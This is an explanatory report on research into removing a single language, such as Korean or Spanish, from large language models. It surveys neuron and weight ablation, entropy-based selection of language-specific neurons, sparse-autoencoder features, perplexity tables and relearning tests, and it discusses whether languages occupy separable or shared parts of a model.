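# Removing a Whole Language from a Language Model: A Test of Whether Capabilities Can Be Removed Cleanly

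## What removing a language means and how it is tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It learns many languages because developers train it on enormous collections of documents that contain them. Several research groups have tried to remove one language, such as Spanish or Korean, from a model while leaving its other abilities alone. Some wanted to learn how a model handles many languages at once. Others used the language as a stand-in for abilities that a developer might want to delete for safety reasons, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Both kinds of work bear on whether anyone can remove a broad ability from a neural network completely and without damaging the rest.

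### The parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare word may take several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that a verb can agree with a subject ten words earlier. A feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons, then processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count a neuron as active when its output is above zero. By their figures, Meta's LLaMA-2 has about 352,000 neurons in its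 7-billion-parameter version and 2.29 million in its 70-billion-parameter version.

The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in these calculations. Training repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the token that came next in the training text more probable. Any ability a model has in Korean is therefore stored somewhere in its weights, but nothing marks which ones matter for Korean.

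The most common experiment is ablation, in which researchers set chosen neurons or weights to zero or another fixed value and see what the model loses. The choice of value matters because a given neuron may rarely output zero in normal use. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sets some groups of neurons to zero and others to their average activation on text in another language.

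### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of what a model has lost is its error in predicting the next token. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to it, take the natural logarithm, and reverse the sign. The average over the text is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, in the notation of *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025):

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

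Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $x_t$ given the tokens before it.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

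Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a modest change in loss can be a very large change in perplexity. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove Korean from a small model of English and Korean. One of their methods raised the Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38, which raised the perplexity from about 32 to about 238,000. The English loss rose from 4.94 to 4.99, and the perplexity from 139 to 147. The tokenizer has roughly 256,000 tokens, so the model predicted Korean little better than random guessing would.

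Another method in the same paper drove the Korean loss to around 35, far higher than blind guessing would produce. The model had become confident in wrong tokens, which does not mean it knew even less Korean. A small adjustment to the output can remove a high loss of this kind. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, which worked on removing Spanish, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted a correction to the model's output scores before reporting most of their losses. In a companion experiment on biology, they also checked that the average loss had not risen merely because a few tokens had become extremely improbable while the others stayed easy to predict.

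### Four things that "removing a language" can mean

If a modified model always answers Korean prompts correctly but in English, whether it has lost Korean depends on what we mean by losing a language.

In one sense, a model has lost Korean if it no longer answers in Korean. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) measures this with a language presence rate, the share of outputs in which a language detector finds a given language. For example, if one output is in English, one is in Japanese, and one is an English sentence that quotes a Japanese greeting, Japanese appears in two of the three, so its rate is 0.67. A model that no longer produces any Korean would have a Korean rate of zero. But a low rate is weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to use a language. Tang and colleagues mention that LLaMA-2 tends to reply in English to Chinese queries, even though nobody had removed its Chinese.

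A stricter meaning is that the model can no longer write Korean even when a tester tries to make it. The tester can supply the first half of a Korean sentence and see how the model continues it, or measure perplexity on Korean text. The example doesn't establish this, because a model that never starts writing in Korean may still continue a Korean sentence fluently.

A still stricter standard requires that the model no longer understand the language. The model in the example doesn't meet it, because it answers Korean questions correctly. The right test asks questions in Korean and accepts answers in any language. Perplexity is a poor measure of understanding because it measures the probability given to Korean tokens, and a model could follow a Korean text well while being unable to produce one. Tang and colleagues give an example that comes close. They switched off the Chinese-specific neurons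 in LLaMA-2 and asked it in Simplified Chinese to speak as a climber on the summit of Everest. (Language-specific neurons are those active mostly on text in one or two languages.) The reply jumbled Traditional characters with English sentences and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's name, but it was still a speech by a climber on the summit, so the model had understood at least that request.

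Finally, a model might lose what it learned through the language. If its training text described a village festival only in Korean, the test is to ask about the festival in English. A model can lose either the language or this knowledge without losing the other. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes an attempt to block facts in the language in which the model had learned them while keeping them available in other languages. None of the methods succeeded. In the other languages, a score for access to the targeted facts, based on overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.774 to between 0.045 and 0.108. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) instead targets the same set of facts in five languages, with the aim of preserving all five languages.

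### Reading a table of results

An experimenter uses two collections of text to specify what to remove and what to keep. The forget set shows the capability to be removed, for instance Korean documents, and the retain set shows the capabilities to be kept, for instance English documents. In privacy research, the two sets together usually make up all the training data. Lee and colleagues point out that research on capabilities defines the sets more loosely, and that they can be curated samples that need not come from the training data. Loss of performance on anything other than the target is called collateral damage.

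When a model can use several languages, researchers remove each in turn and test all of them after every removal. The results go into a square table, with a row for each language removed and a column for each language tested. The diagonal cells show the intended effect on the removed language, and the rest show unintended damage to the other languages. An ideal method would greatly reduce the model's ability in each removed language and leave the others unaffected.

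The table below, from Tang and colleagues, shows four of their six languages. They switched off the neurons specific to one language at a time in the largest LLaMA-2 model and had GPT-4 grade the model's written answers from 1 to 10. Diagonal cells are in bold.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
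| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | **2.46** | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | **2.50** | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | **2.01** | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | **1.84** |

The top two rows are controls. Switching off random neurons moved these scores by at most 0.16, so differences of that size mean little. In the Chinese row, Chinese clearly fell the most, by 1.84 points, but the other three languages also fell by 0.55 to 0.63. The effect was much less specific in the Spanish row, where Spanish lost 1.50 points and French lost slightly more, 1.62. Spanish did lose a larger share of its starting score, 43 percent against 39 percent for French. Starting scores matter in these tables, particularly for a language like Japanese that was already close to the bottom of the scale.

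Some tables instead report changes in perplexity, where a larger number means more damage. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) does this and reports very small effects off the diagonal. Tang and colleagues also made a perplexity table, for the smallest LLaMA-2, and call the effects on other languages there negligible. The removal looks cleaner in that table than in the graded answers. Tables that compare only languages also don't measure damage to arithmetic or general knowledge, which has to be tested separately. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested reading comprehension in seven languages and added MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

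### Suppression and removal

One method that Li and colleagues tested shows that test results can suggest a language has been removed when the model has lost nothing. They ran the model on text in the target language and recorded the range of its internal activations. Whenever a later query produced activations inside that range, the system stopped and printed "Your query is not valid." Scores dropped sharply for most of the target languages, and the method spared the other languages better than their other method did. But it left the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can delete the check.

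A capability is suppressed when the model stops showing it but the weights still hold most of what is needed to restore it. Suppression can also happen inside the weights, where it is harder to spot. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) criticises the field for judging unlearning mostly by outputs, which cannot show whether the knowledge has left the weights. In one case it cites, changing the question format was enough to bring back supposedly deleted information.

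The relearning test is the standard way to tell the difference. The experimenter retrains the modified model on forget-set text and records how fast the capability returns. Lee and colleagues used about 8 million tokens of Korean over 500 training steps. They repeated the run at ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and at each point kept the result from the run that had recovered the most.

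Any model will learn Korean if it sees enough Korean, so the test compares how quickly the modified model relearns it with how quickly a filtered model learns it. The filtered model, which some papers call the oracle, is trained from scratch without the forget-set text. The language counts as removed if the modified model is about as slow to regain the capability as the filtered model is to learn it. The LessWrong post *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports a parallel experiment on arithmetic in which even the filtered model reached 50 percent under retraining. Without that baseline, a score of 50 percent in a modified model would look like a failure to remove anything.

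*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by the paper's lead author, explains why speed is informative. If the structure behind a capability is still in the weights, training only has to reconnect it to the output, which takes much less change than rebuilding it. Experiments support this intuition well, but the essay acknowledges that no formal argument shows it must hold.

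### Why researchers chose languages

Tang and colleagues switched off languages to learn how models process many languages and to steer which one a model replies in. Shilov and colleagues were instead interested in safety, and they describe removing Spanish as a proxy for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their method requires training models from scratch. The models they had the resources to train, with 64 million and 254 million parameters, were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, but models of that size can learn to predict simple Spanish.

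Shilov and colleagues also wanted data with known labels, because nobody can say for certain which documents in real training data teach something dangerous. They had a model translate a set of simple English stories into Spanish, so they knew the language of every text. They could then deliberately mislabel a chosen share of the texts and measure the effect.

Li and colleagues note a related limit of their own methods, which can remove only what a dataset can capture. A language meets that condition unusually well. Korean text is easy to collect and hard to confuse with English, and training a filtered model for comparison takes little compute at small scale. Testing on a language may therefore make the methods look more effective than they would be on other capabilities. The AI company Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any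 method to separate.

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from such experiments. Tang and colleagues trace most of a model's proficiency in a language to a small subset of its neurons, which suggests that removing those neurons could remove the language. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) points instead to a core that all languages share, where ablating the top 1 percent of parameters raised one model's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Lee and colleagues argue that unlearning applied to a finished model hides a language but leaves the means of recovering it in the weights. Shilov and colleagues, and more recently Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), prefer to confine a capability to chosen parameters during training so that developers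 can switch them off later.

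## The case that a language occupies a small, separable part of a model

A model needs Korean spelling, word endings and vocabulary only for Korean, but facts, arithmetic and the ability to follow an argument are useful in every language. Training might therefore store the general abilities once and add a small extra part for each language. If so, anyone who found the Korean part could delete it and remove little besides Korean. Tang and colleagues compare such parts to Broca's area and Wernicke's area, regions of the human brain that support particular language functions.

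If Korean occupies a small, separable part of a model, some neurons should respond to Korean, switching them off should damage only Korean, and switching them on should make the model write Korean.

### Finding the neurons for a language

To find language-specific neurons, Tang and colleagues feed the model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and count how often each neuron is active. If a neuron is active on 72 percent of French tokens and 4 percent each of Spanish and Chinese tokens, dividing each figure by their sum, 80 percent, gives activation shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

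The next step measures how unevenly those shares fall across the languages. The measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), is

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'_k \log p'_k$$

where $p'_k$ is the neuron's activation share for language $k$. In the example, the French share contributes 0.095 and the other two contribute 0.150 each, so the entropy is about 0.39. A neuron that was equally active on all three languages would have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible value for three languages. A low score therefore marks a specialised neuron.

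The score doesn't depend on how active the neuron is overall. A neuron active on 0.72 percent of French tokens and 0.04 percent of tokens in each of the other languages would also score 0.39, even though it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and also require a minimum level of activity. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a neuron counts as French only if it is active on more than 51.5 percent of French tokens.

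A neuron can pass that threshold for more than one language. The method picked out about 23,000 neurons in this model, but the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so many of the "language-specific" neurons belong to two or more languages.

### Switching the neurons off and on

Setting these neurons to zero raised LLaMA-2's perplexity mainly in the targeted language. Tang and colleagues found similar patterns in BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, and in three other model families. Other ways of choosing 1 percent of the model worked less well. For example, when they ranked neurons by average activation instead of by how often they were active, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also damaged the model's Spanish.

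The language-specific neurons cluster in LLaMA-2's early and late layers. In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, the second layer holds about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 hold about 100 each, and the last four hold more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of the same sentence in different languages were most alike in the middle layers, where these neurons are scarce. The researchers suggest that the early layers convert each language into a common form and the last layers convert the result back into words.

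Language-specific neurons are not always concentrated at both ends of a model. By the paper's counts, the first nine of BLOOM's 30 layers contain five such neurons in total, while the last layer contains about 1,800. These counts include a neuron once for each of its languages.

Tang and colleagues also switched neurons on. When they raised each one to its average level for the desired language, the share of Indonesian questions that LLaMA-2 answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent.

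Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) found further support with a different method in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*. They scored each neuron on how well its average output distinguished a target language from five others, then kept the 1,000 neurons whose output rose most reliably on that language and the 1,000 whose output fell most reliably. In XGLM, a small multilingual model, the sets for any two languages overlapped by less than 5 percent. Without a prompt, XGLM originally never wrote German, but after they fixed its German neurons at their typical values for German, it did so in 95 of 100 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 was harder to control. The average share of its texts in the intended language rose only from 14.5 to 35.7 percent.

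### Damage to other languages

The graded answers from the largest LLaMA-2 fit the view less well, since switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the model's score slightly more in French than in Spanish. Without its Vietnamese neurons, the model lost 0.96 points in Vietnamese, 1.00 in French and 1.02 in Spanish. Without its Japanese neurons, it lost 1.02 points in Japanese and 1.09 in Chinese.

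Across the six languages that Tang and colleagues graded, answers lost an average of 1.39 points in the targeted language and 0.63 in each of the others, much more than they lost when random neurons were switched off. Tang and colleagues did not grade answers in English, so their results don't show whether the model's strongest language got worse too.

Similarity between languages explains some of the damage. Spanish and French are closely related, and Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, probably because they have many written characters in common. Vietnamese is harder to explain because it is unrelated to French and Spanish, although all three use the Latin alphabet.

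Perplexity made the removal look much cleaner than the graded answers did, and model size is unlikely to explain the difference. The graded answers came from a larger model, and Tang and colleagues found that neurons in larger models tend to be more specialised in a single language, which should have made the removal cleaner.

A more likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. To measure perplexity, the experimenter gives the model a real French text and scores its prediction of each token, so every prediction follows correct French. When the model writes an answer, it continues from its own words, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong. An increase in error that looks negligible for one token can therefore ruin a 200-token answer, because the model has 200 chances to make a mistake.

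Answering in the wrong language probably explains little of the drop in grades. When Tang and colleagues got the model to answer nearly all Indonesian questions in Indonesian, the average grade rose by only 0.12, so GPT-4 does not seem to have penalised answers in other languages very much.

### Regions made of individual weights

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, searched for a language's weights instead of its neurons. They continued training LLaMA-2 on text in one language and estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take too long, so they approximated the change as $|g_j\theta_j|$, where $\theta_j$ is the weight and $g_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes with it.

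They did this for six languages and took the top 1 percent of weights for each. From each set they then discarded any weight that also appeared in another language's set, which was meant to leave out the core that all languages share. Zeroing what remained in the 7-billion-parameter model gave these changes in perplexity:

| Region removed | Perplexity in that language | Other languages most affected |
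|---|---|---|
| Russian | 12.1 to 41.4 | Ukrainian, 9.4 to 22.6 |
| Arabic | 6.8 to 135.0 | Persian, 6.5 to 43.4 |
| Spanish | 17.1 to 64.5 | Italian, 14.9 to 27.0; Portuguese, 15.3 to 26.9 |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 to 27.8 | None by more than 11 percent |
| Korean | 5.0 to 13.1 | Japanese, 10.9 to 15.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 to 12.1 | Japanese, 10.9 to 12.9 |

Removing the Russian region more than tripled perplexity in Russian and more than doubled it in Ukrainian. Perplexity in most other languages changed much less. In Spanish, for example, it went from 17.1 to 17.9.

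The procedure may account for some of this neat separation. Zhang and colleagues defined the regions using six languages, none of which is in the right-hand column. They removed the overlap between Russian and Spanish but never looked for overlap between Russian and Ukrainian. A region can therefore look specific to Russian simply because the comparison included no closely related language.

Zhang and colleagues also tested knowledge after removing the Arabic and Vietnamese regions, but not the Russian one. They used MMLU, which is in English, a language they had not tried to remove. Accuracy fell from 42.46 percent to 39.27 percent without the Arabic region and to 39.68 percent without the Vietnamese one. Guessing alone would score about 25 percent, so the model lost between 16 and 18 percent of its advantage over guessing, though they describe the drop in accuracy as minimal.

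On an exam in Arabic, removing the Arabic region cut accuracy from 25.6 to 1.5 percent, which is lower than a model that understood no Arabic would score by guessing at random. The removal made the model far more likely to choose option A, and the researchers had dropped every question whose correct answer was A. A model that nearly always chose A would therefore score close to zero, however much Arabic it understood.

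Some languages also seem much easier to separate than others, even within one model. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, searched BLOOM for neurons that contribute unusually strongly to one language's typical pattern of activity. Switching off the Indonesian neurons raised Indonesian perplexity by 1,498 percent and no other language's by more than 6 percent, which is close to ideal. Switching off the Arabic neurons raised Arabic perplexity by 309 percent, but also raised every other language's by between 47 and 109 percent, whereas switching off a slightly larger random set, 10 percent of the model's neurons, raised perplexity by only 10 to 13 percent. The Spanish neurons mainly affected Spanish, but switching them off raised its perplexity by only 17 percent.

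A shared script may matter more than shared ancestry. Persian is not related to Arabic, but it uses a form of the Arabic script, and the model became much worse at Persian when Zhang and colleagues removed the Arabic region. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* provides similar evidence. It compares neurons identified with normal text to neurons identified with shuffled text. In two Llama models, zeroing the neurons identified with both did the most damage, and the Hindi output showed spelling failures. Zeroing the neurons identified only with normal text, which presumably depend on word order, did much less damage and even lowered perplexity in English and French.

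Related languages also affect each other in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, which measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recordings of people's brain activity. Removing English-specific or French-specific parameters weakened the predictions more for English and French participants than for Chinese participants. All these effects were smaller than those of removing the core parameters that the languages share.

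### Why English seemed to have so few neurons

In the largest LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found only 836 neurons specific to English, against 4,980 to 6,154 for each of the other six languages. They suspect that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. English made up 89.7 percent of LLaMA-2's training text, and none of the other six made up more than 0.16 percent. If the model handles other languages partly through English, the neurons that serve English will be active on text in every language, and a measure based on entropy will not count them as specific to English.

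BLOOM is a useful comparison because only about a third of its training text was English. The paper's counts for each layer add up to 445 English neurons, against 551 for Vietnamese, the next lowest, and 2,823 for Indonesian, the highest. English still has the fewest, but the gap is much smaller, as the explanation predicts.

More recent work suggests that LAPE also missed many English neurons. It counts a neuron as active only when its output is above zero, but many newer models use neurons whose outputs can be slightly negative. For example, a neuron might output about −0.2 on English text and −0.05 on text in other languages. That difference distinguishes English, but LAPE would record the neuron as inactive in every language.

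*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's outputs. For each pair of languages, it calculates how far the two distributions of outputs overlap:

$$S_{k,k'} = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right)dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of output value $v$ on text in language $k$. The overlap is 1 if the neuron's outputs have the same distribution on both languages and 0 if the two distributions share no values. A neuron counts as English if its outputs on English overlap very little with its outputs on every other language.

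Between 63 and 72 percent of the English neurons found this way had a negative average output on English text. In Llama-3.1 8B, intervening on LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage to English, but intervening on the new set raised the English loss on Wikipedia text by 1.47, more than quadrupling perplexity.

The researchers could also use the neurons with negative averages to switch the model from English to another language. This succeeded 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 1 percent when they used LAPE's English neurons.

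Whether English looks separable also depends on how researchers rank the neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the loss. Ablating the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the top English neurons was clearly selective in only five. In a second test, on nine models, they ranked neurons by how strongly each responded to the two languages. The Chinese and English ablations were each selective in seven of the nine. Wu and colleagues conclude only that some language-specific structure can be located in most models, and that the measure affects which language looks separable and how cleanly.

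### Features instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call superposition. A neuron that seems specific to French might also help with legal terms or dates, so ablating it would damage those as well. Researchers have tried to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to describe the activity in one layer as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. They call these directions features and hope that each one has a single meaning.

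In the version that Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the network turns the model's activity $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

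ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training keeps most feature strengths at zero. To find a French feature, Deng and colleagues take each feature's average strength on French text and subtract its average strength on text in nine other languages.

They then remove the feature while the model runs. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, the new activity is

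$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

This deletes the part of the activity that lies along the feature and keeps the rest. For example, if the activity is (3, 4) and the feature points along the first axis, the result is (0, 4).

In Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1 models, removing just the top two features for a language raised the loss far more in that language than in the others, though the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. In some layers, removing two French features together did more damage to French than the sum of removing each one separately. Related languages did not always separate cleanly. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, French's second feature was also among the top two for Spanish, which explains why the Spanish loss rose there too. The ablation results do not include English.

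These results are some of the best evidence that a language can depend on a very small part of a model's activity. But the features might do more to switch a language on than to store knowledge of it. Deng and colleagues found that the Spanish feature became stronger on a French or Korean noun when it came at the end of a Spanish sentence. The feature therefore seems to track the language of the passage as well as the words in it. Removing it could badly disrupt the model's Spanish while leaving Spanish grammar and vocabulary in the weights.

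*LangFIR* (2026) is consistent with that interpretation. In Gemma 3 1B, as few as two features were enough to steer the model's output into a chosen language. Two features could plausibly indicate which language to use, but could hardly contain the language itself.

### Newer models and the problem with zero

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models. Related languages again had many neurons in common. In Llama-3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about two-thirds of each language's set. English again had very few neurons, 61, while every other language had at least 269. The neurons were mostly in the later layers, as in BLOOM, with little sign of the cluster near the input that Tang and colleagues had found in LLaMA-2.

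Setting neurons to zero did not always work in these models. Gurgurov and colleagues asked 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons for widely used languages one after another, to see which language the model would answer in next. To get the effect they wanted, they had to set the neurons to −1 in Llama-3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Even then, the models gave some answers in English, Spanish and French.

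Setting a neuron to zero is a poor way to turn it off in a model like Llama-3.1, where neurons' outputs are above zero only about a quarter of the time. For many neurons, zero is higher than usual. Setting a neuron to −1 is also strange, because SiLU, the function that produces these outputs, never goes below about −0.28, so the neuron could not reach −1 by itself. Doing so pushes the model away from a language rather than removing the language's machinery.

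*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids both problems by setting each neuron to its average output on the other languages. It provides probably the strongest evidence for the view so far. In Llama-3.1 8B, the method selected 2,972 neurons across seven languages, about 0.65 percent of the total. Intervening on one language's neurons raised the loss in that language by 1.198 on average, which more than tripled perplexity, and raised the loss in the others by 0.006, which increased perplexity by less than 1 percent. The researchers also changed the outputs of randomly chosen neurons by equally large amounts. This raised the loss by only 0.013, so the size of the change does not explain the damage.

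Chinese was an exception. Disabling the few neurons specific to Chinese had almost no effect, because 93 percent of the neurons associated with Chinese also responded to at least one other language. Disabling a set of 232 neurons common to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese, so removing Chinese with this method also removes a good deal of Japanese.

The single-language cuts also left most of the models' reading ability in place. Llama-3.1 8B originally averaged 47 percent on a multiple-choice reading test where guessing would score 25. Cutting a language's neurons lowered the score in that language by about 5 points on average, or 22 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. SmolLM3, a smaller model, lost 27 percent of its advantage. The near-zero effect on Chinese pulls these averages down, but the models evidently kept much of their reading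 ability. Scores on school mathematics problems in five languages fell more, by an average of 9.4 points for Llama and 7.8 for SmolLM3. All these scores were measured immediately after the cut, before any relearning test.

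## The case that languages share parts that cannot be cut separately

When researchers disabled the neurons specific to a language, the models kept much of their ability to read it. One explanation is that a model reads Korean mostly with parts it also uses for English, Spanish and every other language. Deleting only the neurons specific to Korean would then leave most of the model's Korean in place, and deleting the shared parts would ruin the other languages too.

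### Cutting the shared core

The most dramatic evidence comes from *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, by Yang Cui and colleagues. They studied six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They trained separate copies of each model on a few books in English, Chinese and French and recorded how sensitive the loss was to each weight. The English books, for example, were *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The importance of a weight $w$ for a given language is

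$$\text{importance}(w) = |w| \times \left(|g_1| + |g_2| + \dots + |g_T|\right)$$

where $g_t$ is the rate at which the loss on text in that language changes with the weight at training step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. A weight scores highly if it is large and if small changes to it would have changed the loss a lot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a similar product to find their linguistic regions.

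To find the shared core, Cui and colleagues added up each weight's scores for the three languages and took the top 1 percent in every component of every layer. To find the weights specific to French, they converted each language's scores to percentile ranks and subtracted the higher of the English and Chinese ranks from the French one. A weight at the 90th percentile for French, the 30th for English and the 20th for Chinese would get 60 points. A weight at the 99th percentile for French and the 98th for English would get at most one point, even though it matters more for French than the first weight does.

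Setting the core to zero raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That is about 25 times the perplexity of guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens. Cui and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict grammatical properties of a sentence, such as the depth of its syntax tree, from the model's internal activity. With the core set to zero, these classifiers did worse in all three languages.

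Cuts of the same size to the language-specific weights did much less harm. Cui and colleagues describe the damage as selective and graded, but give no perplexity figures for it. The model's representations of the three languages stayed clearly apart, whereas the core cut had made them partly overlap. The evidence that each cut mainly affected its own language comes from the comparison with brain recordings, which is a very indirect measure of whether a model can still use French.

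The collapse also doesn't show that the core weights are specific to language. Some weights may be essential because they keep activity throughout the network in a workable range, and losing them would ruin arithmetic or computer code just as badly. A control that deleted randomly chosen weights makes it unlikely that the number of deleted weights alone explains the damage. But Cui and colleagues accept that general corruption of the model could explain part of their result and suggest repeating the experiment with cuts of different sizes.

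The scoring rule also has a weakness. It adds up each weight's scores for the three languages, so a weight that scores 12 for English and zero for the others would rank above one that scores 3 for each. Some of the "shared" core could therefore be weights that matter mainly to one language.

### How a language can be both separable and shared

These results are consistent with the experiments in which disabling a language's neurons barely affected other languages, because the two kinds of cut remove different things. Methods for finding language-specific neurons or weights exclude any that matter to several languages, however much the target language depends on them.

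Suppose a model relies heavily on 1,000 weights for French, and 950 of them are just as important for English. Deleting the other 50 could badly damage French, because the model must get spelling, vocabulary and word endings all right to write a correct sentence. English would be unaffected, so the removal would look clean, even though 95 percent of the weights the model relied on for French would remain. Deleting all 1,000 would remove them but would also damage English.

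Nobody has measured how much of a model's machinery for one language is shared with others, and the proportion probably varies between languages and models. Selective damage alone doesn't show whether a language is mostly separate or mostly shared, because it can occur in either case.

### What the languages have in common

Researchers who study what happens inside models have found shared parts directly. Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same features for smallness and opposites became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

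*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to show that models share features for grammatical concepts across very different languages, even though grammar seems less likely to be shared than meaning. If a model has a common way of representing plurals or tenses, the parts specific to Korean are mostly its vocabulary, its script and the particular forms its grammar takes.

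*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) identified neurons associated with particular concepts in one language, then used those neurons to make the model generate text. Neurons found using Swahili never produced Swahili. The model tended to express the concepts in English or Chinese instead, and neurons found using Spanish sometimes produced Portuguese. Deleting the neurons found for a concept using Swahili would therefore probably damage that concept in other languages.

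*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether shared representations result from training mostly on English by training models on different proportions of it. The representations formed even when the training text included no English or had no dominant language, so a more balanced training set would not prevent them. Altering a small set of features in a model's last layers could also change its output language. This is consistent with a model that does most of its processing in a form shared across languages and sets the output language near the end.

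### Separating shared directions from the remainder

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to cut the shared and separate parts independently. They translated TOFU, a collection of invented facts about fictional authors, from English into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and also made versions of the Chinese and Hindi texts in Latin letters.

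For each language, they looked for the directions in the model's weights that encoded these facts. A direction is a pattern of changes across many weights at once, and a group of directions is called a subspace. They found each language's subspace by comparing the weight changes from learning the facts with those from unrelated tasks. The directions common to all the languages formed a shared subspace, and the directions left over for each language formed its remainder.

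Removing the shared subspace made the models forget the facts in every language. Removing one language's remainder made them forget mainly in that language, where their general performance also dropped modestly. In the other languages, they forgot little and performed almost as well as before.

Removing the shared subspace damaged the models' knowledge of the facts, although Lizzo and Heck's summary of this first result is that the removal "harms all languages". The models still scored well on the benchmark's tests of other knowledge, so they could evidently still use the languages. The experiment is good evidence that a model stores a fact largely once, in a form that several languages share, but much weaker evidence that the languages themselves cannot be separated.

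Other results in the paper support the idea of shared storage. For every language Lizzo and Heck tested, the models forgot more of the facts in that language when the facts were unlearned in all the other languages than when they were unlearned in just one. But unlearning in English carried over better to Hindi in Latin letters than to Hindi in its usual Devanagari script, so some of what is specific to a language seems to be tied to its script.

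### Neurons shared by several languages

Many neurons serve a few languages, rather than just one or all of them. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, counted these neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems in ten languages. They selected neurons using the entropy method of Tang and colleagues, adapted to also favour very active neurons, and then counted the languages in which each one was active more often than a fixed threshold.

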